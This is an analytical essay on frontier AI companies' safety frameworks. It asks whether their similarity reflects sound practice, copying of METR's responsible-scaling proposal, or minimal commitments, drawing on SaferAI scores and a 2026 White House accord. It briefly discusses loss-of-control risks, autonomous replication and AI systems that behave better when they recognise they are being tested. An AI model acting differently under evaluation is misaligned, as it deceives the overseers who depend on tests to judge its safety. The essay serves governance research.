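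The third matters most. The standards earned their reputation in industries where companies could estimate how likely and how severe a failure would be, then check those estimates against experience. The frameworks mostly lack an explicit link to likelihood and severity, so the standards' track record does not carry over to the frameworks' thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues did not test whether the frameworks reduce risk, and they do not present the match with the standards as proof of it.

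### What experts have endorsed

Surveys of experts provide a different kind of check. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 practices in April and May 2023, a few months before Anthropic published the first framework. Fifty-one replied, including 25 who worked at AI companies. They rated whether companies trying to build human-level AI should follow each practice, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

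On average, 85.2% of the experts somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement, and a majority supported 49 of the 50. Agreement reached 98% for risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, safety restrictions and outside audits of models, among others. Experts therefore supported several of the shared elements before any company had put them in a framework, which is some evidence for the sound-practice view. However, the survey was not fully independent of the companies, because Schuett and colleagues took some of the statements from what AI companies were already doing or planning.

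The wording probably increased agreement too. Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. One statement, for instance, included the phrase "appropriate safety restrictions", which is hard to oppose. None of the 50 statements included a requirement to set capability thresholds in advance. The closest was that companies should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but it didn't define "sufficiently".

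That statement averaged 1.6, with company employees at 1.4 and everyone else at 1.9. The gap was not statistically significant, but it runs against the pattern across all 50 statements. Company employees were the most supportive group overall, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics.

The survey can be used to support the frameworks, but it also suggests that they have important omissions. Respondents supported outside audits before deployment as strongly as almost anything else, yet the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues studied differ over when to involve outsiders and how much to let them do. More recently, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported a high level of expert agreement on research priorities, but also found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that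 the methods are useful but that companies don't always use them well.

The EU's code of practice requires developers to meet the "state of the art" in several areas, so it matters who decides what qualifies. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that neither the code nor the AI Act settles what makes a practice state of the art or who should decide. If common practice among developers were enough, whatever they agreed on would automatically qualify. The Future Society and its co-authors at Oxford want the wider expert community to take part in the decision.

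### Which elements have a tested ancestry

The case for sound practice is much stronger for some elements than for others, and is probably strongest for model-weight security. Model weights are files, and organisations have long experience of protecting valuable files from thieves and dishonest employees. Developers can adopt existing information-security standards, as Schuett and colleagues' respondents thought they should. How much protection is enough remains unsettled. The same respondents favoured security that would eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies, which is far more than an ordinary company needs.

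Governance review also has a long history in risk management, and the AI companies have borrowed part of it. ISO 31000 makes top management responsible for risk and a separate body responsible for overseeing management. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the leading AI companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. By 2025, OpenAI's framework gave a board committee an oversight role, and Anthropic's gave decisions to a named officer and the chief executive.

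Only some deployment mitigations have long been in use elsewhere. Banks and other businesses have long checked customers' identities and monitored their accounts, but training a product to refuse dangerous requests began with language models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) calls the whole set "nascent" and documents known limitations. Testing is also new. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) found "little scientific consensus" on how best to evaluate particular safety concerns.

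Capability thresholds have hardly any precedent. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. But a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it has, and scientists have often studied what that pathogen does to people. An AI developer has to discover what its model can do and then guess how much this would help an attacker. After more than two years of work on its thresholds, Anthropic reported that they had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

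Safeguards against loss of control have the least existing practice to draw on. In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* found no broad consensus on whether to include risks from increasingly autonomous systems. Seven months later, the Forum reported that a consensus was emerging, but described these risks as "entirely novel" and without established methods of assessment. The companies were closer to agreeing that frameworks should cover these risks, but no closer to agreeing on what to do about them. Traditional safety engineering is of limited help because AI systems, unlike mechanical parts, may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

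### Judging a young field by its direction

Supporters of the frameworks can reply that no field starts out mature. Anthropic (2026) argues that risk governance in such a fast-moving area should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and the Forum expects companies to revise their frameworks as they learn. On this view, the frameworks should be judged by whether each version improves on the last rather than by whether today's thresholds are correct.

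Companies do revise their frameworks. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, whereas ISO reviews its standards every five years. But a company can revise a rule because it has learned something or because the rule has become inconvenient, and an outsider may struggle to tell which. A revision counts in a company's favour if it responds to evidence and makes the rules stricter. Google's new lower-level thresholds, which should draw attention to some dangers earlier, are a reasonable example. A revision looks worse if it loosens a rule just as the rule begins to constrain the company, and Anthropic's rewording of its upper threshold for biological weapons is open to that suspicion.

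Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's unconditional commitment to halt, but added regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a public roadmap of safety goals. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that the company won't follow. GovAI hopes other companies will adopt the reports and roadmaps, but worries that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, the frameworks could continue to converge while becoming less protective.

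Companies also learn some things from experience much faster than others. In two years of use, Anthropic learned that its thresholds were hard to apply, but it could not learn whether they were in the right place, because a badly chosen threshold can produce the same uneventful record as a good one. A company may still be right to defend its threshold as a sensible first attempt. But if several companies make the same first attempt, their agreement may reflect only a shared starting point.

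## The view that agreement reflects imitation and common authorship

The frameworks have a shared starting point. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". Every element that METR later counted in twelve companies' frameworks fits within that proposal. If the companies worked mainly from the proposal and from one another's documents, their twelve similar frameworks may reflect only one or two independent judgements.

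Sociologists have studied this kind of resemblance for decades. The best-known account is DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (2000), which first appeared in 1983. It starts from the paradox that once a set of organisations forms a recognisable field, rational people who try to change their own organisations end up making them all more alike. It describes three processes that lead to this result, each of which would leave different evidence in the frameworks.

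| Process | Why organisations become alike | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | An authority they depend on expects it | Companies adopt frameworks around official deadlines and follow an official list of contents |
| Mimetic | Managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful | Later frameworks reuse earlier terms and numbers, especially where nobody knows the right answer |
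| Normative | Staff and advisers share training, contacts and ideas of good work | The same people, advisers or templates stand behind several documents |

The theory predicts the most imitation where goals are unclear, the technology is poorly understood and professional ties are close. Frontier AI fits that description well. But careful companies working separately could also arrive at similar policies, so similarity alone can't show copying. Shared arbitrary details are stronger evidence of it, because companies working separately would probably not choose the same ones.

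A company may copy a practice because it has visibly worked elsewhere, or only because many companies, or an admired one, have it. The first kind of copying passes on some evidence that the practice works. Companies that copied a framework in 2024 could not have had much evidence of this kind, because no framework had yet been tested against the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

### The 2023 proposal and its descendants

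METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a company to state what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. All nine elements METR counted in 2025 fit under the proposal's five components.

| Component in 2023 | Question for the company | Elements in the 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue? | Capability thresholds |
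| Protections | Which current measures are necessary to contain the risk? | Model-weight security, deployment mitigations |
| Evaluation | How will the company catch early warning signs? | Full elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Response | Will it pause if protections fall behind? | Conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Accountability | How can others check compliance, and how may the policy change? | Accountability, update policy |

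METR compiled its list from the first published policies, but at least one of those policies came directly from METR's own work. The count therefore partly measures how far METR's idea has spread.

That policy was Anthropic's, and its acknowledgements suggest that Anthropic drew on METR's work, not the reverse. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the idea of responsible scaling, which "inspired our approach", and called its expertise "instrumental" in the design of the evaluation procedures. The publication dates alone would give the opposite impression, because Anthropic's policy came out slightly before METR's proposal, which cites an Anthropic blog post on responsible scaling.

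METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the proposal's intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Karnofsky also wrote a 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities, which METR recommends to companies looking for sample thresholds, and he commented on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. In practice, the normative process involves a small group of people who know the problem well and work on several of the documents.

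METR openly hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and Anthropic was equally open about hoping its own would inspire other companies and policymakers. A British cabinet minister and a Californian state senator were already discussing responsible scaling.

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, calls these two frameworks and Anthropic's the "first wave". The case for borrowing is less direct here, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose their own names and terms. But they kept the central mechanism, in which a model's abilities determine which safeguards the company must have.

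Governments then helped to spread the idea. Under the Seoul Commitments, companies agreed to produce frameworks containing what Pistillo calls "the core elements" of the existing policies. METR had three frameworks to compare in August 2024, and METR (2025) listed twelve in March 2025. The deadline companies had accepted in Seoul fell between those dates. The timing suggests government pressure, but the pressure can't have been very strong, since several signatories ignored the deadline.

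Seventeen Chinese developers also made a set of voluntary commitments in 2024, which Pistillo considers a similar initiative. They promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risk throughout an AI system's life. The developers may have been following the Seoul commitments, or the outline may be so general that almost anyone writing about AI risk would produce it.

### Borrowed words and numbers

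Some of the later frameworks contain wording that their writers probably borrowed. The clearest case is Magic's, which lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (ARA)" as a threat. METR used this name and abbreviation in 2023 for its research on whether AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves. Magic could have used a more common term, "self-replication", which METR says companies had used in commitments announced by the White House.

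Microsoft and OpenAI share a more substantial phrase. In the excerpts collected by METR, OpenAI's Critical level for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that can help an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's covers a model that meaningfully improves an expert's ability to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat". The two companies are very unlikely to have arrived at this wording separately. The excerpts alone don't show which company wrote it first. OpenAI's comes from a version published after Microsoft's framework, but OpenAI had already had a framework for more than a year when Microsoft's appeared.

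Other similarities are weaker evidence. Google calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". One company may have borrowed from the other, or both may have chosen obvious words. Microsoft rates risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI uses some of the same labels, but security teams also commonly use these labels to rate software flaws.

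Matching numbers can be stronger evidence of copying than matching words. Anthropic's 2024 policy has two triggers for new tests, a fourfold increase in computing power and the passage of six months. Both reappear in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders'. A company needs some rule about when to test again, but a threefold or fivefold increase would have been just as easy to defend. The template cites an article from December 2024, so METR probably took the figures from Anthropic, a year after Anthropic had taken the original idea from METR.

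The template has square brackets for the name of a committee or auditor, and blank lines for the company's thresholds. A company that filled in the blanks would have all nine elements in METR's count, no matter how lenient its thresholds were. METR warns that many details are only illustrative. On its web page *Published company policies*, METR adds that its drafts "do not represent recommendations" and offers support to companies considering a policy.

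METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) makes borrowing even easier. METR put it in the public domain and had already offered an earlier version in English, French and Chinese. The 2025 draft relies mainly on the EU's code of practice and secondarily on METR's comparison of company frameworks. Companies that use the template can therefore borrow wording that METR took partly from other companies.

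The draft's threshold for chemical and biological weapons shows why this could matter. A model reaches the threshold if it significantly increases the chance that non-experts could make a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. To make the threshold usable, METR notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each took precautions because one of their recent models might have reached a similar level. The draft then presumes that any model that scores similarly to those models on biological tests has also reached the threshold, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, shows otherwise.

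This is a sensible precaution, since a smaller company may have no biologists of its own. But the original three decisions reflected uncertainty. If a dozen companies adopted the presumption, they would all use the same test score to mark danger, and an outsider could easily mistake their agreement for a dozen separate findings about where the danger begins.

The existence of a template doesn't show that any particular company used it, and the contents of the frameworks suggest that companies did not copy one another wholesale. Pistillo concluded in January 2025 that the field "lacks a harmonized approach" and that the existing policies differed substantially. The disagreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over cyber thresholds is further evidence against wholesale copying. Imitation explains the shared outline and some of the vocabulary well, but it explains much less of the content.

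### The same people in companies and governments

Companies sometimes defend their frameworks by pointing out that laws and international agreements include the same elements. CSIS finds that governments mostly did not examine the problem separately, so this overlap provides little confirmation.

CSIS compared nine texts: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul Commitments, and a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS concludes that the texts "evolved together" between late 2023 and 2025, because largely the same people and organisations worked on them. It thinks the "Brussels effect", in which other countries end up following European rules, is an unlikely explanation, partly because the first internationally influential text on frontier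 AI was President Biden's 2023 executive order.

CSIS names several connections among the people and groups that shaped the European and American rules. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's S.B. 1047, a strict bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Shortly afterwards, Bengio became chair of the European working group on technical risk mitigation, which helped to write the code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the code's transparency group and also co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned after the veto. State lawmakers coordinated with one another. Many of the same civil society groups contributed in both Europe and the United States, in some cases with money from the same philanthropic funders. Largely the same companies also gave their views, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

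Some overlap is unavoidable in a field with so few experts, and the participants wanted different things. Companies and civil society groups, for instance, argued hard over outside evaluation. But the overlap makes the agreement between companies and governments less informative. CSIS cites an Oxford comparison that found a great deal of alignment between company frameworks and the European code, and treats it as a sign of global coherence. Since the companies helped to shape the code, and its drafters could read the companies' frameworks, the frameworks and the code would probably have aligned even if both were wrong. The overlap extends to the reviewers. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, one of the main outside assessments of the frameworks, although its assessment has not been favorable.

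CSIS has more direct evidence about laws than about company policies, because it did not compare the companies' own frameworks, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators is separate from the policy it applies to itself. The acknowledgements and shared wording are better evidence about the frameworks.

### Before and after the law

All twelve frameworks existed by March 2025. The European code became final that summer, and California passed its law, S.B. 53, in September. The original agreement on headings therefore can't have come from companies obeying a legal requirement.

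But companies could see the requirements coming. California's legislature had already passed S.B. 1047, which would have required a safety protocol. By January 2025, the European code was in its second draft, which included a "Safety and Security Framework" containing much of what the first companies had written voluntarily. A company writing its first framework that winter had good reason to include whatever regulators seemed likely to ask for.

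The influence of law is much easier to see in later documents. The European code requires companies to always analyse four risks: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In METR's December 2025 table, only Google's framework covered something like all four, in a version published after the code was final. OpenAI's separate framework for European and Californian law covers exactly these four, although the company's Preparedness Framework leaves out manipulation. The code's list is the simpler explanation for this difference, though OpenAI may have come to believe that manipulation deserved its own category.

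Anthropic also has a separate legal document, a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Longterm Wiki dates to March 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had rewritten its voluntary policy, which now has no threshold for cyberattacks. Compliance documents may therefore become more alike while the companies' own policies diverge. The worst version of this would be what sociologists call "decoupling", in which an organisation adopts the form that others expect without changing what it does (Boxenbaum, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*). A second document doesn't prove decoupling, since a company may follow both. But anyone who counts common elements in future will have to specify which document they are using, and agreement between the legal documents will mostly be evidence of what the law requires.

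States also copy one another's laws. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" after S.B. 53, as New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards California's wording. Earlier bills had defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths. California lowered the threshold to 50 in its final text, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts then did the same. It is hard to think of any evidence about AI that would lead four states to choose 50 independently.

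### What copying would discredit

Copying can spread good practice as easily as bad. A company that copies an effective safeguard is as well protected as the company that invented it, and a small developer would probably do better with METR's template than with its own first attempt. METR also gave reasons for its proposal that anyone can assess without knowing how many companies accepted it. Its main argument was that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a conditional rule. If development stops only when tests find dangerous abilities, people who expect such abilities soon get a safeguard, and people who don't expect them lose little. As METR pointed out, this works only if the tests are accurate.

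Some companies clearly made their own choices. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others, and that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophe. These departures count against the idea that every company followed the same template. They give less support to the sound-practice view, because the companies departed from the common approach in different directions. All four frameworks also lack at least two of METR's nine elements, so the most complete agreement is among companies that stayed closer to the original outline.

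Imitation discredits the argument from the number of companies that have adopted an element. If later companies adopted capability thresholds because earlier ones had them (economists call a run of such decisions an information cascade), the later adoptions add almost nothing to the case for thresholds. The argument that laws require the same things is weaker for a similar reason. The case for model-weight security weakens less than the case for the other elements, because it draws on experience from outside this small community. Both of METR's templates, for example, use RAND's security levels.

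Common authorship also means that one mistake can affect every framework. Nearly all depend on tests to reveal a dangerous ability before it does harm. METR warned in 2023 that the science was "very new" and that nobody could be sure of building tests that gave reliable warnings without constant false alarms. Anthropic called its first policy a "current best guess". If that guess was wrong, having twelve frameworks provides little more protection than having one.

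Imitation can't explain, though, why companies kept some parts of the original proposal and changed others. METR foresaw that a cautious company might feel forced to continue because its competitors would not stop, and it suggested an exception. The company could continue if it had exhausted every other way to prevent the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was "no longer safe". By contrast, OpenAI's exception for competition requires the company to conclude that relaxing its safeguards adds no meaningful risk.

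## The view that agreement reflects the least that every firm will accept

On this view, the frameworks look alike because they contain the commitments that no company minded making. A company that borrows a policy can leave out anything it expects to regret. Competitors want to avoid much the same problems, such as delayed releases, embarrassing audit findings and figures that newspapers could use against them, so they would tend to leave out the same things.

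Suppose a government asks five companies to sign one statement about outside audits. Four would accept an audit every year, but the fifth would accept only one every five years. A statement that all five will sign can therefore require at most one audit every five years. AI companies did not negotiate their safety frameworks together, but the result is similar, because the frameworks share a provision only to the extent that the least willing company includes it.

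If this view is right, stronger provisions should exist in some frameworks while most companies do without them.

### What SaferAI measured

The best evidence on this point comes from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the ratings organisation SaferAI. METR's count recorded whether each framework had an element, whereas SaferAI scored how fully each company had committed itself, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept from each kind of danger. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary approach, and it scores lower for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will".

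The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more checked all 780 for consistency.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
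| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
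| **Peer ceiling** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |
| **Gap in percentage points** | 31 | 22 | 33 | 55 | 36 |

The peer ceiling is the score a developer would get if it adopted the best provision in any peer's framework on every criterion. For example, Anthropic scores 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk and 0% for a management risk committee, while G42 scores 25% and 90%. If these two criteria counted equally, Anthropic would average about 38% and G42 about 58%, while a company with Anthropic's officer and G42's committee would average about 83%. Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling is 54%, which is three times the median score and 20 points above the best actual score. Stronger provisions therefore exist, but no company has adopted most of them.

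The same table gives an upper limit on how much the companies have in common. The opposite of the peer ceiling would be a framework that has, on each criterion, the weakest provision of any of the twelve companies. In each group, it can't score higher than the lowest-scoring company, so its overall score is at most (7 + 5 + 5 + 7) / 4 = 6%. Cohere and Naver are hardly at the frontier, so it is fairer to repeat the calculation for the five companies that SaferAI regards as leading in model capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The limit is then (22 + 21 + 5 + 12) / 4 = 15%. Although METR found 89 of a possible 108 elements, the companies' written frameworks have very little content in common.

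The two highest scores in the table fit this view less well. They belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly with each other. If competition held every company down to the common minimum, these two should not score above the rest.

The scores are also limited evidence of what companies will accept. They rate documents, so a very careful company can score low because it publishes little, and a company can score high by promising a lot even if it does little. They also measure whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company can earn full marks for defining a threshold that is far too high. Deciding whether a provision earns 25% or 50% takes judgement. SaferAI also helped G42 to write the framework that came third. Finally, the criteria are deliberately aspirational, so 34% shouldn't be read like an exam mark.

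The peer ceiling of 54% may overstate what a leading developer would be willing to sign. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision comes from a company outside the leading five. SaferAI suggests that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that ambitious promises may be easier to make for a company under less pressure to carry them out.

### Known practice and missing methods

The gap between the median and the ceiling is much larger for governance (55 points) than for risk analysis (22 points). SaferAI suggests that companies are failing to adopt governance practices that already exist, while for risk analysis there may be no mature practice to adopt.

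Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company needs no new science to appoint an auditor. Yet seven of the twelve companies score 0% for internal audit, and eight score 0% for a senior risk officer. Only OpenAI and Naver score above 25% for a board committee that oversees risk. Size doesn't explain the omissions, since Google DeepMind and Meta score lower on governance than Nvidia or Naver. Some of these companies may well have auditors and committees that their frameworks don't mention, but if so, they have chosen not to promise the public that those people will check their AI safety work.

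All twelve companies score 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. This governance result is particularly hard to explain by missing methods, because such a promise requires no technical work. It does carry a risk of embarrassment, and on this view companies avoid that kind of risk.

Risk analysis, by contrast, has a ceiling of 39%, so even a company that combined the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would score poorly. No company says how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the risk became unacceptable, and companies can plausibly justify this omission because such probabilities are hard to estimate. The scores for safeguards also fit this explanation. The ceiling is 74% for security measures, which companies can borrow from ordinary computer security, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse, most of which are new.

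But missing methods can't explain everything in this group. No company scores above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them may succeed. Companies know how to measure something similar. OpenAI measured how often Astra refused such attempts, but had not said in advance what rate would be good enough.

### How the wording stays weak

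A company can include an element in its framework but word it so that the company isn't bound to act. Halting conditions are the best example. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks, but no company scored more than 50% when SaferAI rated how clear and binding their halting policies were. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as a pause. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". This commits xAI to very little, because xAI decides whether a risk is justifiable and may keep the system running even if it is not. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level is firmer, but does not cover withdrawing a model already in use.

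Companies also put off saying what their safeguards will be. In the versions that SaferAI read, Anthropic detailed its security measures for its second safety level but described those for the third mostly as outcomes to achieve. OpenAI was specific about security at its High level but not at Critical. G42 defined its safeguards for three levels and left out the fourth. In each case, the company gave less detail for the levels where safeguards would be most expensive. A cautious engineer might do the same, since nobody knows exactly how to secure a model that doesn't exist yet. But an outsider can't judge in advance whether an unspecified safeguard will be adequate, and the company will have to specify it when it has the most to lose from a strict standard.

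The frameworks often leave the harms undefined. Google says its thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either phrase. OpenAI and xAI give figures, but different ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe once thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or once the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. A chemical attack that killed 500 people and injured nobody else would therefore exceed xAI's limit but not OpenAI's. Neither company states the highest probability of such an event that it would accept. SaferAI's example of a complete standard includes one: a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Without a probability limit, a company could accept a one-in-a-million risk or a one-in-ten risk and comply with its framework in either case.

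Vague wording can have a legitimate purpose. SaferAI points out that a framework can be a tool for a company's own learning, and a company that is still learning needs room to change its mind, so "may" is often more honest than "will". But a framework that leaves the company so much discretion does little to help outsiders hold it to its commitments, and companies publish frameworks partly to reassure them.

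### Rules that depend on competitors

Companies limit their promises most openly in marginal-risk clauses, which compare a model with what is already available or with what competitors do. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described such clauses in the frameworks of all six of its members.

| Company | Wording in 2025 | What other companies' models or practices can change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | The model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Whether the model crosses the threshold |
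| Microsoft | "The marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including models that anyone can download | Whether the model crosses the threshold |
| Amazon | A "material 'uplift'" over other public research or tools | Whether the model crosses the threshold |
| OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase | Which safeguards the company applies |
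| Anthropic | "Might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Which safeguards the company applies |
| Google | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Which safeguards the company applies |

METR's nine elements, the usual list of what frameworks have in common, do not include marginal-risk clauses. Several of the most important frameworks have these clauses, which can weaken the elements on the list.

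These clauses could let standards slip a little at a time. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each model's safeguards let through one dangerous request in 100. Each company's rule allows it to let through one more request per 100 than the comparable model with the weakest safeguards. Company A loosens its filters after customer complaints and now lets through two. Company B compares itself with A and lets through three. C then moves to four and D to five, after which A can go to six. Every company has followed its rule, and every step looked small, but A's model now lets through six times as many dangerous requests as any of the models did at the start.

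The clauses that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in 2025 would limit this slide, because each company had to remain more protective than the competitor it was responding to. If A let through two requests in 100, OpenAI could relax its safeguards only until they let through just under two. This works less well if the competitor is reckless. If a newcomer let through 50 requests in 100, OpenAI could let through 49 and still be more protective. The only remaining limit would be OpenAI's separate promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept that promise. Instead of that promise, Anthropic's clause would have required the company to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate.

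There is an argument for such clauses. If an attacker can already get everything he needs from the newcomer's model, strict filters at OpenAI will inconvenience customers without protecting many people. The Frontier Model Forum worries that fixed thresholds penalise careful companies, and adds that companies may be unable to keep to such thresholds without industry-wide or international standards. A company that loses its customers to a careless competitor also loses any influence it had over the industry's behaviour.

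I find this convincing as a defence of the companies' motives. It is a weaker defence of the frameworks, because it implies that a company can promise only what it could still do if its competitors did less. The Forum suggests a partial remedy: developers would commit to standards at least as strict as the current baseline and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what that baseline is. In the example, this would have stopped Company A from taking the first step. But it would not raise the standard, and any company that refused to join could still lower it.

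### Revisions that lowered the scores

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. Both lost marks for some of the changes.

| Company and versions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside teams would test its safeguards | It "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of what it publishes |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement |
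| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils had a role in governance | An "appropriate governance function" has it |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | The case for a model's safety "will be updated" through new tests and threat models | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One threshold, defined by added harm |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | Automated research threshold with a doubling of the pace of progress as an example | The same threshold without the example |

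SaferAI also found that version 3.0, unlike version 2.0, allowed Google to justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Version 2.0 still depended partly on competitors, though, since it contains the passage about similar protocols that the Forum quotes.

Some of these changes could reflect learning. Google may have found that nobody can reliably tell when research has doubled in speed, which would make that number of little use. Learning is a less plausible reason for a company to stop naming the committees responsible for safety, though it may simply have reorganised them. SaferAI says that outsiders can't easily tell whether a change reflects learning, because the companies did not publish their reasons alongside the changes. Its comparison also lists only changes that lowered a score, so it doesn't show that the new versions were weaker overall. Still, both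 companies changed "will" to "may", which is hard to explain as learning.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause and explained why. Its main reason was that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. SaferAI treats the "extensive public reasoning" behind this change as an example for other companies to follow.

The reasoning may be right, but it is also the best single piece of evidence for the view that companies agree only on what they can all accept. Anthropic had promised more than its competitors and hoped they would follow. When most did not, it moved back towards what they had promised. The decision depended largely on what competitors would do, since Anthropic still recommends stricter measures for the whole industry.

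Such changes can also lower the best score any company gets on a criterion. Anthropic was the only company with full marks for saying how often it would test its models, because it had rules based on both time and computing power. Its policy no longer contains those rules, so the best score on that criterion may now be Naver's 90%.

### An agreement negotiated at the White House

In September 2026, several of these companies negotiated a common text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump published it on 29 September. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

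One of the companies, Meta, drafted much of the accord. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, got the idea from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the companies' leaders met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped shape the text. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

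That is a fair description of a text written to be acceptable to everyone, yet not everyone signed it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. This doesn't prove that they found it too strict, since both companies already have frameworks and a company can decline to sign for many reasons.

The accord is one page long and originally had no deadlines. In December, the signatories agreed on some deadlines with a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The table shows them beside the four commitments, as described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

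| Commitment in September | Deadline set in December |
|---|---|
| Technical controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal staff with enough power to stop models from hacking into systems | Form a team by 31 December 2026 |
| Assessment by independent outsiders | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
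| An independent board committee to review progress reports | "Aim to hold" a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

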